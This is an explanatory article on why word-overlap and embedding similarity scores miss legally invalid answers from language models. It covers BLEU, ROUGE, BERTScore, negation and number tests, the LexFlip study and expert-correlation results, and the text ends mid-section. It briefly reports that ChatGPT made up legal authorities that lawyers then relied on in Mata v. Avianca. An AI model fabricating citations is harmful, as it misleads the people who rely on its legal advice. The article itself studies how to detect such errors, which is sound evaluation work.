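# Why similarity scores miss legally invalid but plausible answers from language models

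## What do similarity scores measure, and what makes a legal answer valid?

People now use language models, which are computer programs that generate text, for many kinds of legal work. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes judges who use them to sort incoming cases and draft documents, lawyers who use them for research and contract review, and members of the public who want a statute explained. Before relying on a model, people need to know how good its answers are. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can count the correct answers. For free text, they often compute a similarity score, which measures how closely the model's answer resembles a reference answer that an expert has written or approved.

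An answer can repeat most of the reference answer's wording and still be legally wrong because it relies on a statute that does not exist, or on a real one that has nothing to do with the client's situation. This section explains how similarity scores are calculated and what a legal answer has to get right.

### Why compare with a reference answer at all?

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade legal writing, describes open-text answers as free prose that applies law to facts, for which no answer key can list every acceptable text. Two competent lawyers will advise the same client in different words and a different order, and sometimes with different legal reasoning, so a computer cannot grade an answer by looking it up in a key. Experts can grade the answers, but legal answers run to many pages, grading them is slow, and graders often disagree.

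The number of answers to check makes this worse. For a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of German law, *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 language models on up to 581 published exam cases, producing nearly 7,000 full case solutions. Human reviewers graded 45 solutions from a separate set of 15 cases.

Researchers in translation and summarization met the same problem two decades earlier. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues noted that human evaluation of translations could take months, while developers wanted to check the effect of daily changes. In *ROUGE*, Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation for one large summarization competition would take more than 3,000 hours. Both papers proposed collecting good human texts once, then using a program to measure how close each machine text comes to them. This method assumes that closer texts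 are better, which is reasonable in translation, where the source text largely fixes what the output must mean, but needs testing in law.

### How the scores work

Overlap scores count shared words. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues built for machine translation, starts from precision: of all the word sequences in the candidate text, what share also occurs in a reference? The program counts single words, pairs, triples and runs of four. It also clips the counts, so that a candidate cannot earn credit for a word more often than the reference contains it. Papineni and colleagues illustrate this with a candidate that consists of "the" seven times over. The reference "The cat is on the mat" contains the word twice, so the candidate's precision is 2/7 and not 7/7. Writing $p_n$ for the clipped precision on sequences of $n$ words, $c$ for the candidate's length and $r$ for the reference's length,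 the score is

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a penalty if the candidate is too short. It lies between 0 and 1.

Papineni and colleagues wrote that BLEU needs to match human judgment only on average over a whole test collection, and that scores for individual sentences will often depart from it. The score also depends on the number of references. One human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. Even with a single reference, BLEU still ranked the translation systems correctly, as long as the references in the collection came from different translators. None of this supports using a BLEU score to judge one particular answer, as a person with a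 legal question would want to do.

ROUGE turns the question around and measures recall, the share of the reference that turns up in the candidate. Lin designed it for summaries, where leaving things out is the main worry. ROUGE-1 uses single words:

$$\text{ROUGE-1}=\frac{\sum_{w}\min\big(\text{count}_{\text{ref}}(w),\,\text{count}_{\text{cand}}(w)\big)}{\sum_{w}\text{count}_{\text{ref}}(w)}$$

That is the number of reference words found in the candidate, divided by the number of words in the reference. ROUGE-L takes word order into account through the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference $X$ of $m$ words and a candidate $Y$ of $n$ words,

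$$R=\frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{m},\qquad P=\frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{n},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much recall counts relative to precision.

Lin's example shows how ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1 differ. The reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in order and gets a ROUGE-L of 0.75 (with $\beta=1$). The candidate "the gunman kill police" gets 0.5. ROUGE-1 gives both candidates 0.75, since both contain "police", "the" and "gunman". ROUGE-L gives a lower score to the candidate that swaps killer and victim, but that score is still half the maximum.

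Embedding scores are meant to compare meaning instead of spelling. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network assigns to a word or text so that items used in similar ways end up close together. Closeness is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

BERTScore does this word by word. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, tested it on machine translation and image captions, and their complaint about overlap scores was that these punish paraphrase. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore uses BERT, a network whose vector for a word depends on the words around it. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in the reference, the program finds the most similar token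 in the candidate and averages these best matches to get recall. It then does the same in the other direction to get precision:

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,s_{ij},\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\,s_{ij},\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between the vectors of the reference's $i$-th token and the candidate's $j$-th token, and $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of tokens in the two texts.

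In theory, BERTScore values run from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues found that in practice they fall in a much narrower band. To correct for this, they computed the average score $b$ of a million randomly paired sentences and rescaled each raw score $R$ as $(R-b)/(1-b)$. If unrelated sentences average 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25. A raw BERTScore of 0.85 therefore should not be read as "85% right", although rescaling leaves the ranking of systems unchanged.

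The remaining method gives each whole text a single vector and takes the cosine between the two:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

A widely used similarity score comes from *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), which by default averages BERT's token vectors into one vector per sentence. Reimers and Gurevych designed it for fast search and clustering, and it cut the time to find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences from about 65 hours to about 5 seconds. Their main tests measured how well the cosine between two sentence vectors tracks human ratings, from 0 to 5, of how related the sentences are.

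Lawyers need a stricter standard than relatedness. Reimers and Gurevych also tested on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where two arguments count as similar only if they make similar claims for similar reasons. When the training data covered all three topics, the base model's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.74. When the training data left out the test topic, the correlation fell to 0.51. Comparing two legal answers is much more like this task than like rating captions or news sentences.

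The formulas differ, but each takes exactly two inputs, a reference answer and a candidate answer. None of them takes in the statutes, the facts of the case or the date on which those facts occurred, so a similarity score can reflect the law only through the wording of the reference answer.

### The legal syllogism

Lawyers have long used the syllogism as a model of a sound answer. *Legal Syllogism Prompting* (2023) describes the legal syllogism as having the same form as Aristotle's argument that all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, and therefore Socrates is mortal. In a legal case, the major premise is the applicable rule, the minor premise is the relevant facts, and the conclusion is the court's judgment.

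Suppose section 14 of a tenancy act lets a tenant reduce the rent if the landlord has not repaired a serious defect within 30 days of written notice. A tenant's heating fails. She writes to her landlord on 1 November, and the heating is still broken on 15 December, 44 days later. Section 14 is the major premise, these facts are the minor premise, and the conclusion is that she may reduce the rent.

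German law students learn to write this argument in four steps, which Nagl and colleagues describe as the German form of the same syllogism. In the *Obersatz*, the student poses the question, here whether the tenant might be entitled to reduce her rent under section 14. The *Definition* sets out what the provision requires and what its terms mean, for instance that a defect is serious if it makes the home unfit for ordinary living. The *Subsumtion* applies each condition to the facts, and the *Ergebnis* states the result. Examiners grade all four steps and give particular weight to how the student ties each condition to the facts. Nagl and colleagues warn that fluent prose can hide a missing *Subsumtion*, where the writer states the rule and the result but never shows that one leads to the other.

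The usual American sequence for legal analysis is issue, rule, application and conclusion, or IRAC. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) define the steps as finding the legal question the facts raise, identifying the rules that govern it, analyzing how those rules apply, and stating the outcome. They use IRAC only to organize their discussion and say that real legal argument is more complicated. For example, IRAC has no step for establishing the facts, although that is a large part of any trial.

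Legal answers are hard to score by resemblance because valid arguments can differ in both their order and their reasoning. German court decisions put the result before the reasons, while the exam style does the reverse. The same syllogism can therefore appear in two orders, but ROUGE-L gives credit only for words that appear in the same order as in the reference answer. More seriously, *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that several valid syllogisms may lead to the same conclusion. The tenant might get her reduction under the general law of contract, because the landlord is not delivering what she pays for. A reference answer that argues from section 14 covers only one of these arguments.

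Under German examination law, as Nagl explains, an examiner must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued. Two good lawyers can differ on what counts as a "serious defect", for example, and an answer is not invalid just because it takes the other side.

### How a legal answer can be invalid

Some answers are invalid even with such latitude. Checking each part of the syllogism can help find them, because an argument can misstate the law, fail to fit the facts, or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. The examples below all come from the tenant's case.

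| What is wrong | Where the argument fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The law does not exist | Major premise | The answer cites section 92 of an act that ends at section 60. |
| The law is no longer in force | Major premise | The answer applies a 60-day repair period, which parliament cut to 30 days the year before the heating failed. |
| The law belongs to another jurisdiction | Major premise | The answer relies on the tenancy act of a neighboring state. |
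| The law does not say what the answer claims | Major premise | The answer cites section 14 for a right to end the lease at once. Section 14 deals only with rent. |
| The law does not fit the facts | Application to the facts | The tenant only telephoned her landlord, and the answer applies section 14 anyway. |
| The conclusion does not follow | Conclusion | The answer finds every condition of section 14 met and concludes that the tenant owes no rent for the rest of the lease. |

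A fabricated citation refers to a provision or case that does not exist. The best-known instance is *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case in which lawyers relied on authorities that ChatGPT had made up. A misapplied provision is real, but the answer cites it for something the provision does not state or applies it to facts it does not cover. This error is harder to spot because a reader who looks up the provision will find that it exists.

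The table also simplifies time and place. The version of a law that applies is normally the one in force when the events took place, and Linna and Linna note that an amending law may bring some of its provisions into force at once and others after transition periods of different lengths. In cross-border disputes, which court may hear the case is a separate question from which country's law governs it. In the European Union, the Brussels I Recast regulation covers the first question and the Rome I regulation covers the second.

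A provision can exist, be in force, say what the answer claims and seem to fit the facts, and still not govern the case because a higher or more specific rule overrides it. Linna and Linna give the example of a consumer protection act that takes precedence over a general trade act. Choosing between the two acts requires working out whether the buyer is a consumer, and quoting the trade act accurately does not settle that. In the table, this error falls under law that does not fit the facts.

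A correct result does not make a legal answer valid. Hu and colleagues observe that a model may produce a legally correct answer through flawed or invalid reasoning. If the answer correctly tells the tenant that she may reduce her rent but cites the nonexistent section 92, she cannot use the advice, because her landlord's lawyer will start by checking the citation.

### How common are similarity scores in legal evaluation?

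Across research on language models in law as a whole, few papers use the similarity scores ROUGE and BLEU. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *AI & Society*) examined 140 papers in this field that had appeared since March 2023. ROUGE appeared in 12 of them (8.5%) and BLEU in 9 (6.4%), and the review calls both uncommon. The most frequent measure, in about 41% of papers, was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for tasks where the model picks a label. BERTScore is not in the review's list, which includes only measures used by at least five papers.

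These percentages understate the role of similarity scores in tasks where they could be used. Much of the work in the review asks a model to classify something, such as whether a contract breaches a rule, which doesn't require ROUGE. Nearly all the papers on predicting court judgments treated the task as classification, yet 23% of them used ROUGE or BLEU. The review also covered only Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed research, so it would have missed benchmarks that circulate as preprints. Hu and colleagues look at free-text tasks separately and name ROUGE-L and BERTScore as the common measures for them. They also list ROUGE among the metrics for Korean, Swiss and Chinese benchmarks.

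Kelsall and colleagues think the overlap scores are a poor fit for law. They argue that valid answers can be phrased in many ways, and that the verdict in a predicted judgment matters far more than the rest, a difference that a count of shared words cannot reflect. They accept that benchmark results can serve as a first filter for models that lack basic competence.

Since 2025 the leading legal benchmarks have moved towards rubrics (lists of criteria fixed in advance) and language models that judge other models' answers, but the older similarity scores are still used alongside them. Nagl and colleagues compute seven similarity scores for every answer in BenGER, including BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and Sentence-BERT cosine, and use a language-model judge for the actual grades.

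*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with Chinese appeals. It pairs 7,351 first-instance judgments with the appeal court's decision in the same case. The model receives the first judgment and any new facts, and has to write the appeal judgment. Yang and colleagues state that measures such as ROUGE fail to capture legal validity, but still report ROUGE-L and BERTScore to complement a language-model judge. The judge scores each text from 0 to 5 on four criteria: whether the verdict matches the real one, the facts are right, the text cites the correct statutes, and the reasoning holds together. A wrong verdict scores zero on the first criterion. As a check, four legal experts graded 50 of the cases, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's.

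The two kinds of measure can rank systems differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from Google, had a ROUGE-L of 0.521 and an average of 2.10 from the judge. QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason step by step, had a ROUGE-L of only 0.277, but the judge gave it 2.46. BERTScore matched the judge somewhat better. The system with the highest BERTScore (0.878) also had the highest average from the judge (2.54). But BERTScore was little help in ranking the systems below it. One with a BERTScore of 0.840 received 1.82 from the judge, while another with 0.834 received 2.39.

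Yang and colleagues also tested their own system with some steps removed. The full system has four program steps, which identify the disputed issues, retrieve statutes, predict the outcome and write the judgment. Without the first two, ROUGE-L rose from 0.272 to 0.331, while the judge's average score fell from 1.97 to 1.87. That drop is small on a five-point scale, but Yang and colleagues explain that the overlap rose because the text repeated the first-instance judgment word for word, although the task was to review that judgment.

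## Why does a legally wrong answer score almost as well as a correct one?

For example, the reference answer to a question about rental deposits might be "The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days after the tenant leaves." If a model writes "may" instead of "must", its answer still shares 12 of 13 words with the reference. But under that wording the landlord has no duty to return the deposit, and a tenant who relies on it may give up money that belongs to her.

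The table compares this answer with three other wrong answers and a correct answer in different words. The figures are calculated with the earlier formulas, ignoring capitalization and setting β to 1 in ROUGE-L.

| Answer | Correct in law? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord *may* return the deposit within 30 days after the tenant leaves | No | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The landlord must *not* return the deposit within 30 days after the tenant leaves | No | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
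| The landlord must return the deposit within *90* days after the tenant leaves | No | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| The *tenant* must return the deposit within 30 days after the *landlord* leaves | No | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| A tenant who moves out is owed the deposit back within 30 days | Yes | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0 |

The correct answer comes last on all three scores. It shares six words with the reference ("the", "deposit", "within", "30", "days" and "tenant"), five of them in the same order. It shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so one of BLEU's four precisions is zero, which makes their geometric mean zero. Some programs smooth the counts to avoid an exact zero, but the score stays low.

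Two of the wrong answers get a perfect ROUGE-1, because neither adding "not" nor swapping landlord and tenant removes any word of the reference. BLEU is the strictest of the three because changing one word stops every sequence that contains it from matching. With "may" for "must", the four precisions are 12/13, 10/12, 8/11 and 7/10, and their geometric mean is 0.79.

### How the cost of an error shrinks

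Suppose a model copies a reference of $n$ words but replaces $k$ of them with words that appear nowhere in the reference. Then $n-k$ words still match, and

$$\text{ROUGE-1}=\frac{n-k}{n}=1-\frac{k}{n}$$

ROUGE-L gives the same value, since the unchanged words keep their order and both texts have $n$ words. Each wrong word lowers the score less in a longer answer.

The tenant with the broken heating might receive a 200-word answer that matches the reference except that it cites section 92, which does not exist, instead of section 14. The fabricated citation lowers the answer's ROUGE-1 by only 1/200, to 0.995. Even BLEU would fall only to about 0.987. A second model might cite section 14 correctly but replace 40 of the 200 words with harmless alternatives. Its answer would get a ROUGE-1 of about 0.80, a drop 40 times as large as the one from the fabricated citation.

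In law, much depends on a few short words. Changing "must" to "may" turns a duty into a choice, and changing "and" to "or" can mean that a tenant has to meet only one condition instead of both. Negations, the names of the parties, amounts, dates and section numbers can each decide a case too. Overlap scores give every word the same weight, so in the deposit sentence, where "the" occurs three times and "must" once, "the" contributes three times as much to ROUGE-1.

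One possible fix is to give rare words more weight, which BERTScore can do. Zhang and colleagues included this option because rare words often reveal more about whether two sentences are similar. Each word's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of references that contain it. In a set of 1,000 legal references, a word found in only one would get a weight of about 6.9, and a word found in half of them about 0.7. A rare section number would therefore count for more, but "must" and "not" would count for less because they are common in legal text. In translation, Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting sometimes helped slightly and sometimes did not help, and they left it off for most of their experiments.

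### Why embedding scores share the fault

Embedding scores are designed to compare meaning, and they solve part of the problem by giving credit for "moves out" where the reference has "leaves". But they also give credit for many words that mean something different than the words in the reference.

A legally wrong answer scores almost as well as a correct one because a neural network learns its vectors from the contexts in which words appear, on the principle that words found in similar contexts have related meanings. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, point out that this principle fails for opposites. Replacing a word with its opposite usually leaves a natural sentence, so opposites occur in much the same contexts as synonyms. For example, both "must" and "may" fit in "The landlord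 ... return the deposit", and "landlord" and "tenant" both appear near "rent", "lease" and "notice period".

BERTScore matches each word of the reference to the most similar word in the answer. Suppose "may" is the best match for "must", with an illustrative cosine similarity of 0.8, and the other 12 words match perfectly. Recall is then (12 + 0.8)/13, or 0.985, compared with 0.92 for ROUGE-1, because BERTScore gives partial credit for the wrong word. In practice, the vectors of the neighboring words would also shift a little, since BERT's vector for a word depends on its context. Scores that average all the word vectors into one have a similar weakness, because a single word is a small part of the average.

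Partial credit can be legally wrong even for words that mean much the same thing in everyday language, such as "automobile" and "vehicle". Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, note that Quebec law defines an automobile as moved by mechanical force, while a vehicle may also move by human force. A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile, so swapping the two words in an insurance clause changes what it covers.

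The network may still hold information that cosine similarity does not show. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, examined the internal vectors of three language models. In the middle layers, cosine similarity barely distinguished pairs of synonyms from pairs of opposites. Yet a simple classifier trained on the vectors of the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, recognized opposites with up to 98% accuracy. Cosine similarity adds up the agreement between two vectors across all their dimensions, so a difference in only a few dimensions hardly changes it.

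### Tests on negation, opposites and numbers

Experiments on ordinary sentences confirm this. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that human raters scored 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Of nine recent embedding models, eight placed the original closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth placed them equally close.

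One example could be a fluke, so Cao repeated the comparison on a large collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated between 0.8 and 1, the original sentence was closer to its partner than to its own negation in 77% of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, which mostly agree but differ in some details, the negation was closer in 52% of cases. Correct legal answers probably resemble this second group more often than the first, since two lawyers seldom include exactly the same details. An embedding score would then rank the correct answer above a flat denial of the reference only about half the time.

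Longer sentences make the change even harder to detect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a grant notice in which funding "may be available". It reports a cosine of 0.96 when the wording is changed to "may very well be available", and 0.98 when the change is a negation.

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, tested 18 measures, partly on short descriptions of programming tasks. BERTScore averaged 0.95 for negated descriptions, 0.95 for descriptions with a word replaced by its opposite, 0.92 for descriptions with synonyms, and 0.82 for unrelated descriptions. BLEU gave negated descriptions 0.79 and those with an opposite word 0.71, but those with synonyms only 0.44. GPT-4o, a language model asked to rate similarity, gave both negated descriptions and those with an opposite word less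 than 0.3, and those with synonyms 0.72.

Embeddings handle numbers even worse than negations, which is worrying in law because legal texts are full of deadlines and section numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 embedding models averaged 54% accuracy on a retrieval test that depended on numerical details, where guessing gives 50%. On four-digit whole numbers (the form of a year), they did no better than guessing. According to *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), many models place numbers that look alike closer together than numbers that are close in value. Such a model could place "30 days" closer to "300 days" than to "29 days". Even a model that represented quantity correctly would help little with section numbers, because sections 14 and 15 may deal with unrelated matters.

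Researchers have had some success in making similarity scores more sensitive to negation. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, retrained an embedding model on tens of thousands of sentence pairs, half of them negations and half paraphrases. Negating a sentence lowered the cosine score by 0.14 before the retraining and by 0.65 afterwards. But replacing a number lowered it by only 0.01 before and 0.02 afterwards. The retrained model also became worse at finding relevant documents. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of training to hedging, which is closer to the difference between "must" and "should". A retrained model will probably handle the kinds of changes in its training data, but a legal answer can go wrong in many other ways.

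Embedding scores still improve on counting words in some respects. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on pairs of questions in which swapping words often changes the meaning, as when flights from New York to Florida become flights from Florida to New York. They measured the chance that a true paraphrase scores above a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. BERTScore reached 0.69, ROUGE-L 0.54 and BLEU 0.53.

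### LexFlip: changing the law and keeping the words

Baral (2026) ran this kind of test on legal text in *LEXFLIP*. The paper looks at simplification, in which a program rewrites a statute or an insurance clause for lay readers and a score is used to check whether the rewrite keeps the legal meaning. The original text serves as the reference answer.

Baral took French sentences from two Quebec statutes, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code, and made one small edit in each that changes its legal force. Some edits replace *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may") or the reverse. Others swap the insurer and the insured, delete a negation, multiply an amount by ten, change "all" to "some", or swap "before" and "after". These make up 310 of the 373 edits. Baral reports the rest, such as swapping "and" and "or", as a separate tier. A grammar filter removed edits that produced faulty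 French, so that a score could not detect an edit by its bad grammar. On average, 93% of the words found in either the original or the edited sentence appeared in both.

Each scorer then rated three pairs: the original sentence $s$ with itself, with its edited version $s'$, and with an unrelated sentence $u$ from the same statutes. Writing $m$ for the score, Baral defines

$$\text{margin}=\frac{m(s,s)-m(s,s')}{m(s,s)-m(s,u)}$$

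The margin is 0 if the edit did not change the score, and 1 if the edited sentence scored as low as an unrelated one. The denominator corrects for the narrow range in which scores such as BERTScore fall in practice.

| Scorer | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment check in both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Language-model judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
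| Word overlap | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Embedding score with the largest margin (LaBSE) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| Embedding score with the smallest margin (a French BERTScore) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 |

The edit lowered the French BERTScore by 0.018, and dividing that by the score's range of 0.807 gives the margin of 0.022. All seven embedding scores (three versions of BERTScore and four cosine similarities between whole sentences) had margins between 0.022 and 0.039. Counting shared words gave a margin of 0.079. The embedding scores were therefore less sensitive to a change in the law than the crude method they were meant to improve on, which fits the partial credit they give for related words.

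The entailment check did much better. It uses a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another, and Baral ran it in both directions and kept the lower result. Both are needed because one direction alone can miss an error. If a landlord must return a deposit, it arguably follows that he may return it, but not the reverse. The check had margins of only 0.424 and 0.473 when run in a single direction.

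The judge, a DeepSeek model, came in between. Its rubric deducts one point out of ten for each legal error, so a clause with its meaning reversed still received 6.69 points on average. Baral blames the rubric more than the model. In a comparison of prompts, the judge's margin was 0.421 with the rubric and 0.687 with a bare instruction. The judge also gave 4.72 points when "must" became "may" but 8.02 when "may" became "must", although both changes alter the law.

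Some kinds of edit were easier to detect than others:

| Edit | Number | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Negation deleted | 21 | 0.333 |
| "Before" and "after" exchanged | 9 | 0.272 |
| Amount multiplied by ten | 21 | 0.256 |
| "Must" changed to "may" | 82 | 0.241 |
| "May" changed to "must" | 111 | 0.167 |
| "All" changed to "some" | 42 | 0.153 |
| "And" and "or" exchanged | 53 | 0.069 |
| Insurer and insured exchanged | 14 | 0.035 |
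| All edits, including kinds not listed | 373 | 0.155 |

These averages cover all 13 scorers in the test, including the judge and the entailment checks, so they make the similarity scores look better than they are. The last kind of edit, which puts a duty on the wrong party, is the most troubling. Its average of 0.035 suggests that even the entailment checks missed most of these swaps, though the figure is rough because it comes from only 14 examples.

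Baral acknowledges the test's limits. No lawyers rated the edits, and Baral assumes that changes such as replacing "must" with "may" alter the law. This seems safe for most edits, though a small expert study would help with the "and" and "or" cases. All the edits follow templates, so a developer could tune a score to catch them without making it better at detecting other legal errors. The edits also resemble contrasts in the data used to train entailment classifiers, which contains many negations and quantifiers, so the margin of 0.670 may partly reflect training on similar sentences.

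The test also has no control group of harmless edits, so it is hard to know how much the entailment score changed because the law changed and how much because the text changed at all. The entailment check was not very reliable even without edits, since a sentence paired with itself scored only 0.784. The missing control matters less for the similarity scores, because they hardly changed when the law did, and a control group could not make that change any larger.

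### Why it isn't enough to rank the identical sentence first

If the purpose of a score is to rank answers, a small difference in the right direction might be enough. In another LexFlip result, all seven embedding scores ranked the original sentence above the edited one in every case, while the two-way entailment check did so in 93% of cases.

A model answers a legal question in its own words, and differences from the reference wording lower its score even when the answer is correct. With the French BERTScore, reversing the law lowers the score by about 2% of the range. A correct answer that loses 3% of the range through its wording will therefore rank below an answer that copies the reference except for reversing the rule.

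In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured how far an embedding vector moves when a short software or clinical instruction is reversed and when it is faithfully rewritten. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they restate it by writing a new sentence. In Frias's examples, a reversal had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and a faithful rewrite about 0.06. Across 20 instructions and nine embedding model setups, the faithful rewrite moved the vector further than the reversal in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3.

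Software developers already use cosines to make decisions this way. Frias audited a working system meant to raise an alarm when rewriting changed an instruction's meaning. It missed all 56 distortions in the test, including a change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which had a cosine of 0.96. Weakening "must" to "should" and changing a quantity were the hardest distortions to separate from faithful rewrites. Frias also tested a grading tool in the software library LlamaIndex. By default, the tool accepts an answer if its cosine with the reference answer is at least 0.8. It accepted 43% to 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

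The same study contains the best evidence in favor of embeddings. Frias wrote more examples in which reversals and faithful rewrites shared equally many words with the original. The reversal moved the vector further than the faithful rewrite did in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two strongest models gave the faithful rewrite the higher score with a probability between 0.79 and 0.90. So the better embedding models do respond to a reversal, but ordinary differences in wording usually have a larger effect. Switching to one of these models did not fix the alarm when Frias tried it on separately written examples. The study is small, with ten pairs for each condition, and none of its texts are legal answers.

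### Older checks and the law students' ratings

Before LexFlip, Beauchemin and colleagues tested similarity scores with two simpler checks. A sentence paired with itself had to score at least 99%, and two unrelated sentences had to score at most 1%. These are reasonable minimum requirements, but a score that only counted shared words could meet both if suitably scaled, because unrelated sentences differ in both wording and legal meaning. Beauchemin and colleagues also selected their unrelated pairs for low ROUGE and BLEU scores, which measure word overlap.

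A metric may pass both checks without being able to detect a small change that alters the law. JUDGEBERT, their own metric, is a French language model they trained to predict human ratings of simplified clauses. It failed both checks on every pair until they added 594 identical and unrelated pairs to its training data, after which it passed both every time. None of the added pairs contains a small change that alters the law. Adding identical and unrelated pairs to the test data also raised BERTScore's correlation with the ratings from 0.46 to 0.94, although BERTScore itself had not changed.

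The two-way entailment scorer would have failed the first of these checks because it gave only 1.3% of identical pairs a score of 99% or more. A researcher following the usual procedure would therefore have rejected the scorer that reacted most strongly in LexFlip.

The ratings came from five law students, who judged 297 clauses from Quebec insurance forms that GPT-4 Turbo had simplified. Each student first decided whether a simplified clause was accurate (7 to 10 points), imprecise (2 to 6) or plainly wrong (1). The student then started at the top of that bracket and took off one point for each error, such as an omission or an invented fact. On average, any two students gave the same rating in only 26% of cases. Baral found that the students formed two camps, with three giving 7.61 points on average and the other two giving 4.34.

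To find out how well a person could do, Baral compared each student's ratings with the average of the other four and found a correlation of 0.597. Among the embedding scores and the entailment check, another French version of BERTScore did best, with 0.482, and the two-way entailment check reached only 0.395. The language-model judge did best of all, with 0.755. The difference in length between the original and the simplified clause, which doesn't measure the content of either, reached 0.641.

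Length agrees so well with the students' grades because each error lost a point, the most common error was leaving something out, and clauses that leave something out tend to be shorter. Length is therefore informative about quality in this collection, but it had the smallest margin in LexFlip because exchanging "must" for "may" hardly changes a sentence's length. Baral also ranked all 13 scorers by agreement with the students and by margin, then compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.75, which is too wide to tell whether the scorers that agree best with the students are also the best at detecting changes in legal meaning.

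## Do similarity scores agree with lawyers' judgements?

Researchers usually defend a similarity score by showing that answers with higher scores also get better grades from experts. In law, this agreement has ranged from almost none to fairly strong, depending on the task, the answers and the graders.

Most of the studies report a correlation. For answers with similarity scores $x_i$ and expert grades $y_i$, Pearson's correlation is

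$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 if scores and grades have no linear relation. A rank correlation applies the same formula to positions in a ranking. The square of $r$ is the share of the variation in the grades that a straight line through the scores accounts for. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of it, and a correlation of 0.2 for only 4%.

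### Weak agreement on summaries and legislative texts

Some of the weakest correlations come from summaries of court decisions. In *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues asked experts to score such summaries. According to Nagl, the experts' scores correlated with ROUGE at 0.13 to 0.21 and with BERTScore at 0.07. ROUGE therefore explained at most about 4% of the variation in the experts' scores, and BERTScore about 0.5%.

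Similarity scores agreed slightly better with expert ratings on Swiss headnotes, which state the main legal points of a decision. Nagl lists a correlation of 0.26 between ROUGE-L and expert ratings for *Unlocking Legal Knowledge* (2025), by Rolshoven, Rasiah and colleagues. A language-model judge that saw the reference headnote also reached only 0.26, so the weak agreement may be partly due to the task or the ratings, not only to measuring word overlap.

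German courts also publish press releases about their decisions. In *CourtPressGER* (2025), by Nagl and three colleagues, experts gave very different ranks to systems with nearly identical ROUGE scores. A language-model judge with five general criteria did detect differences among the ten systems, and its ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.94.

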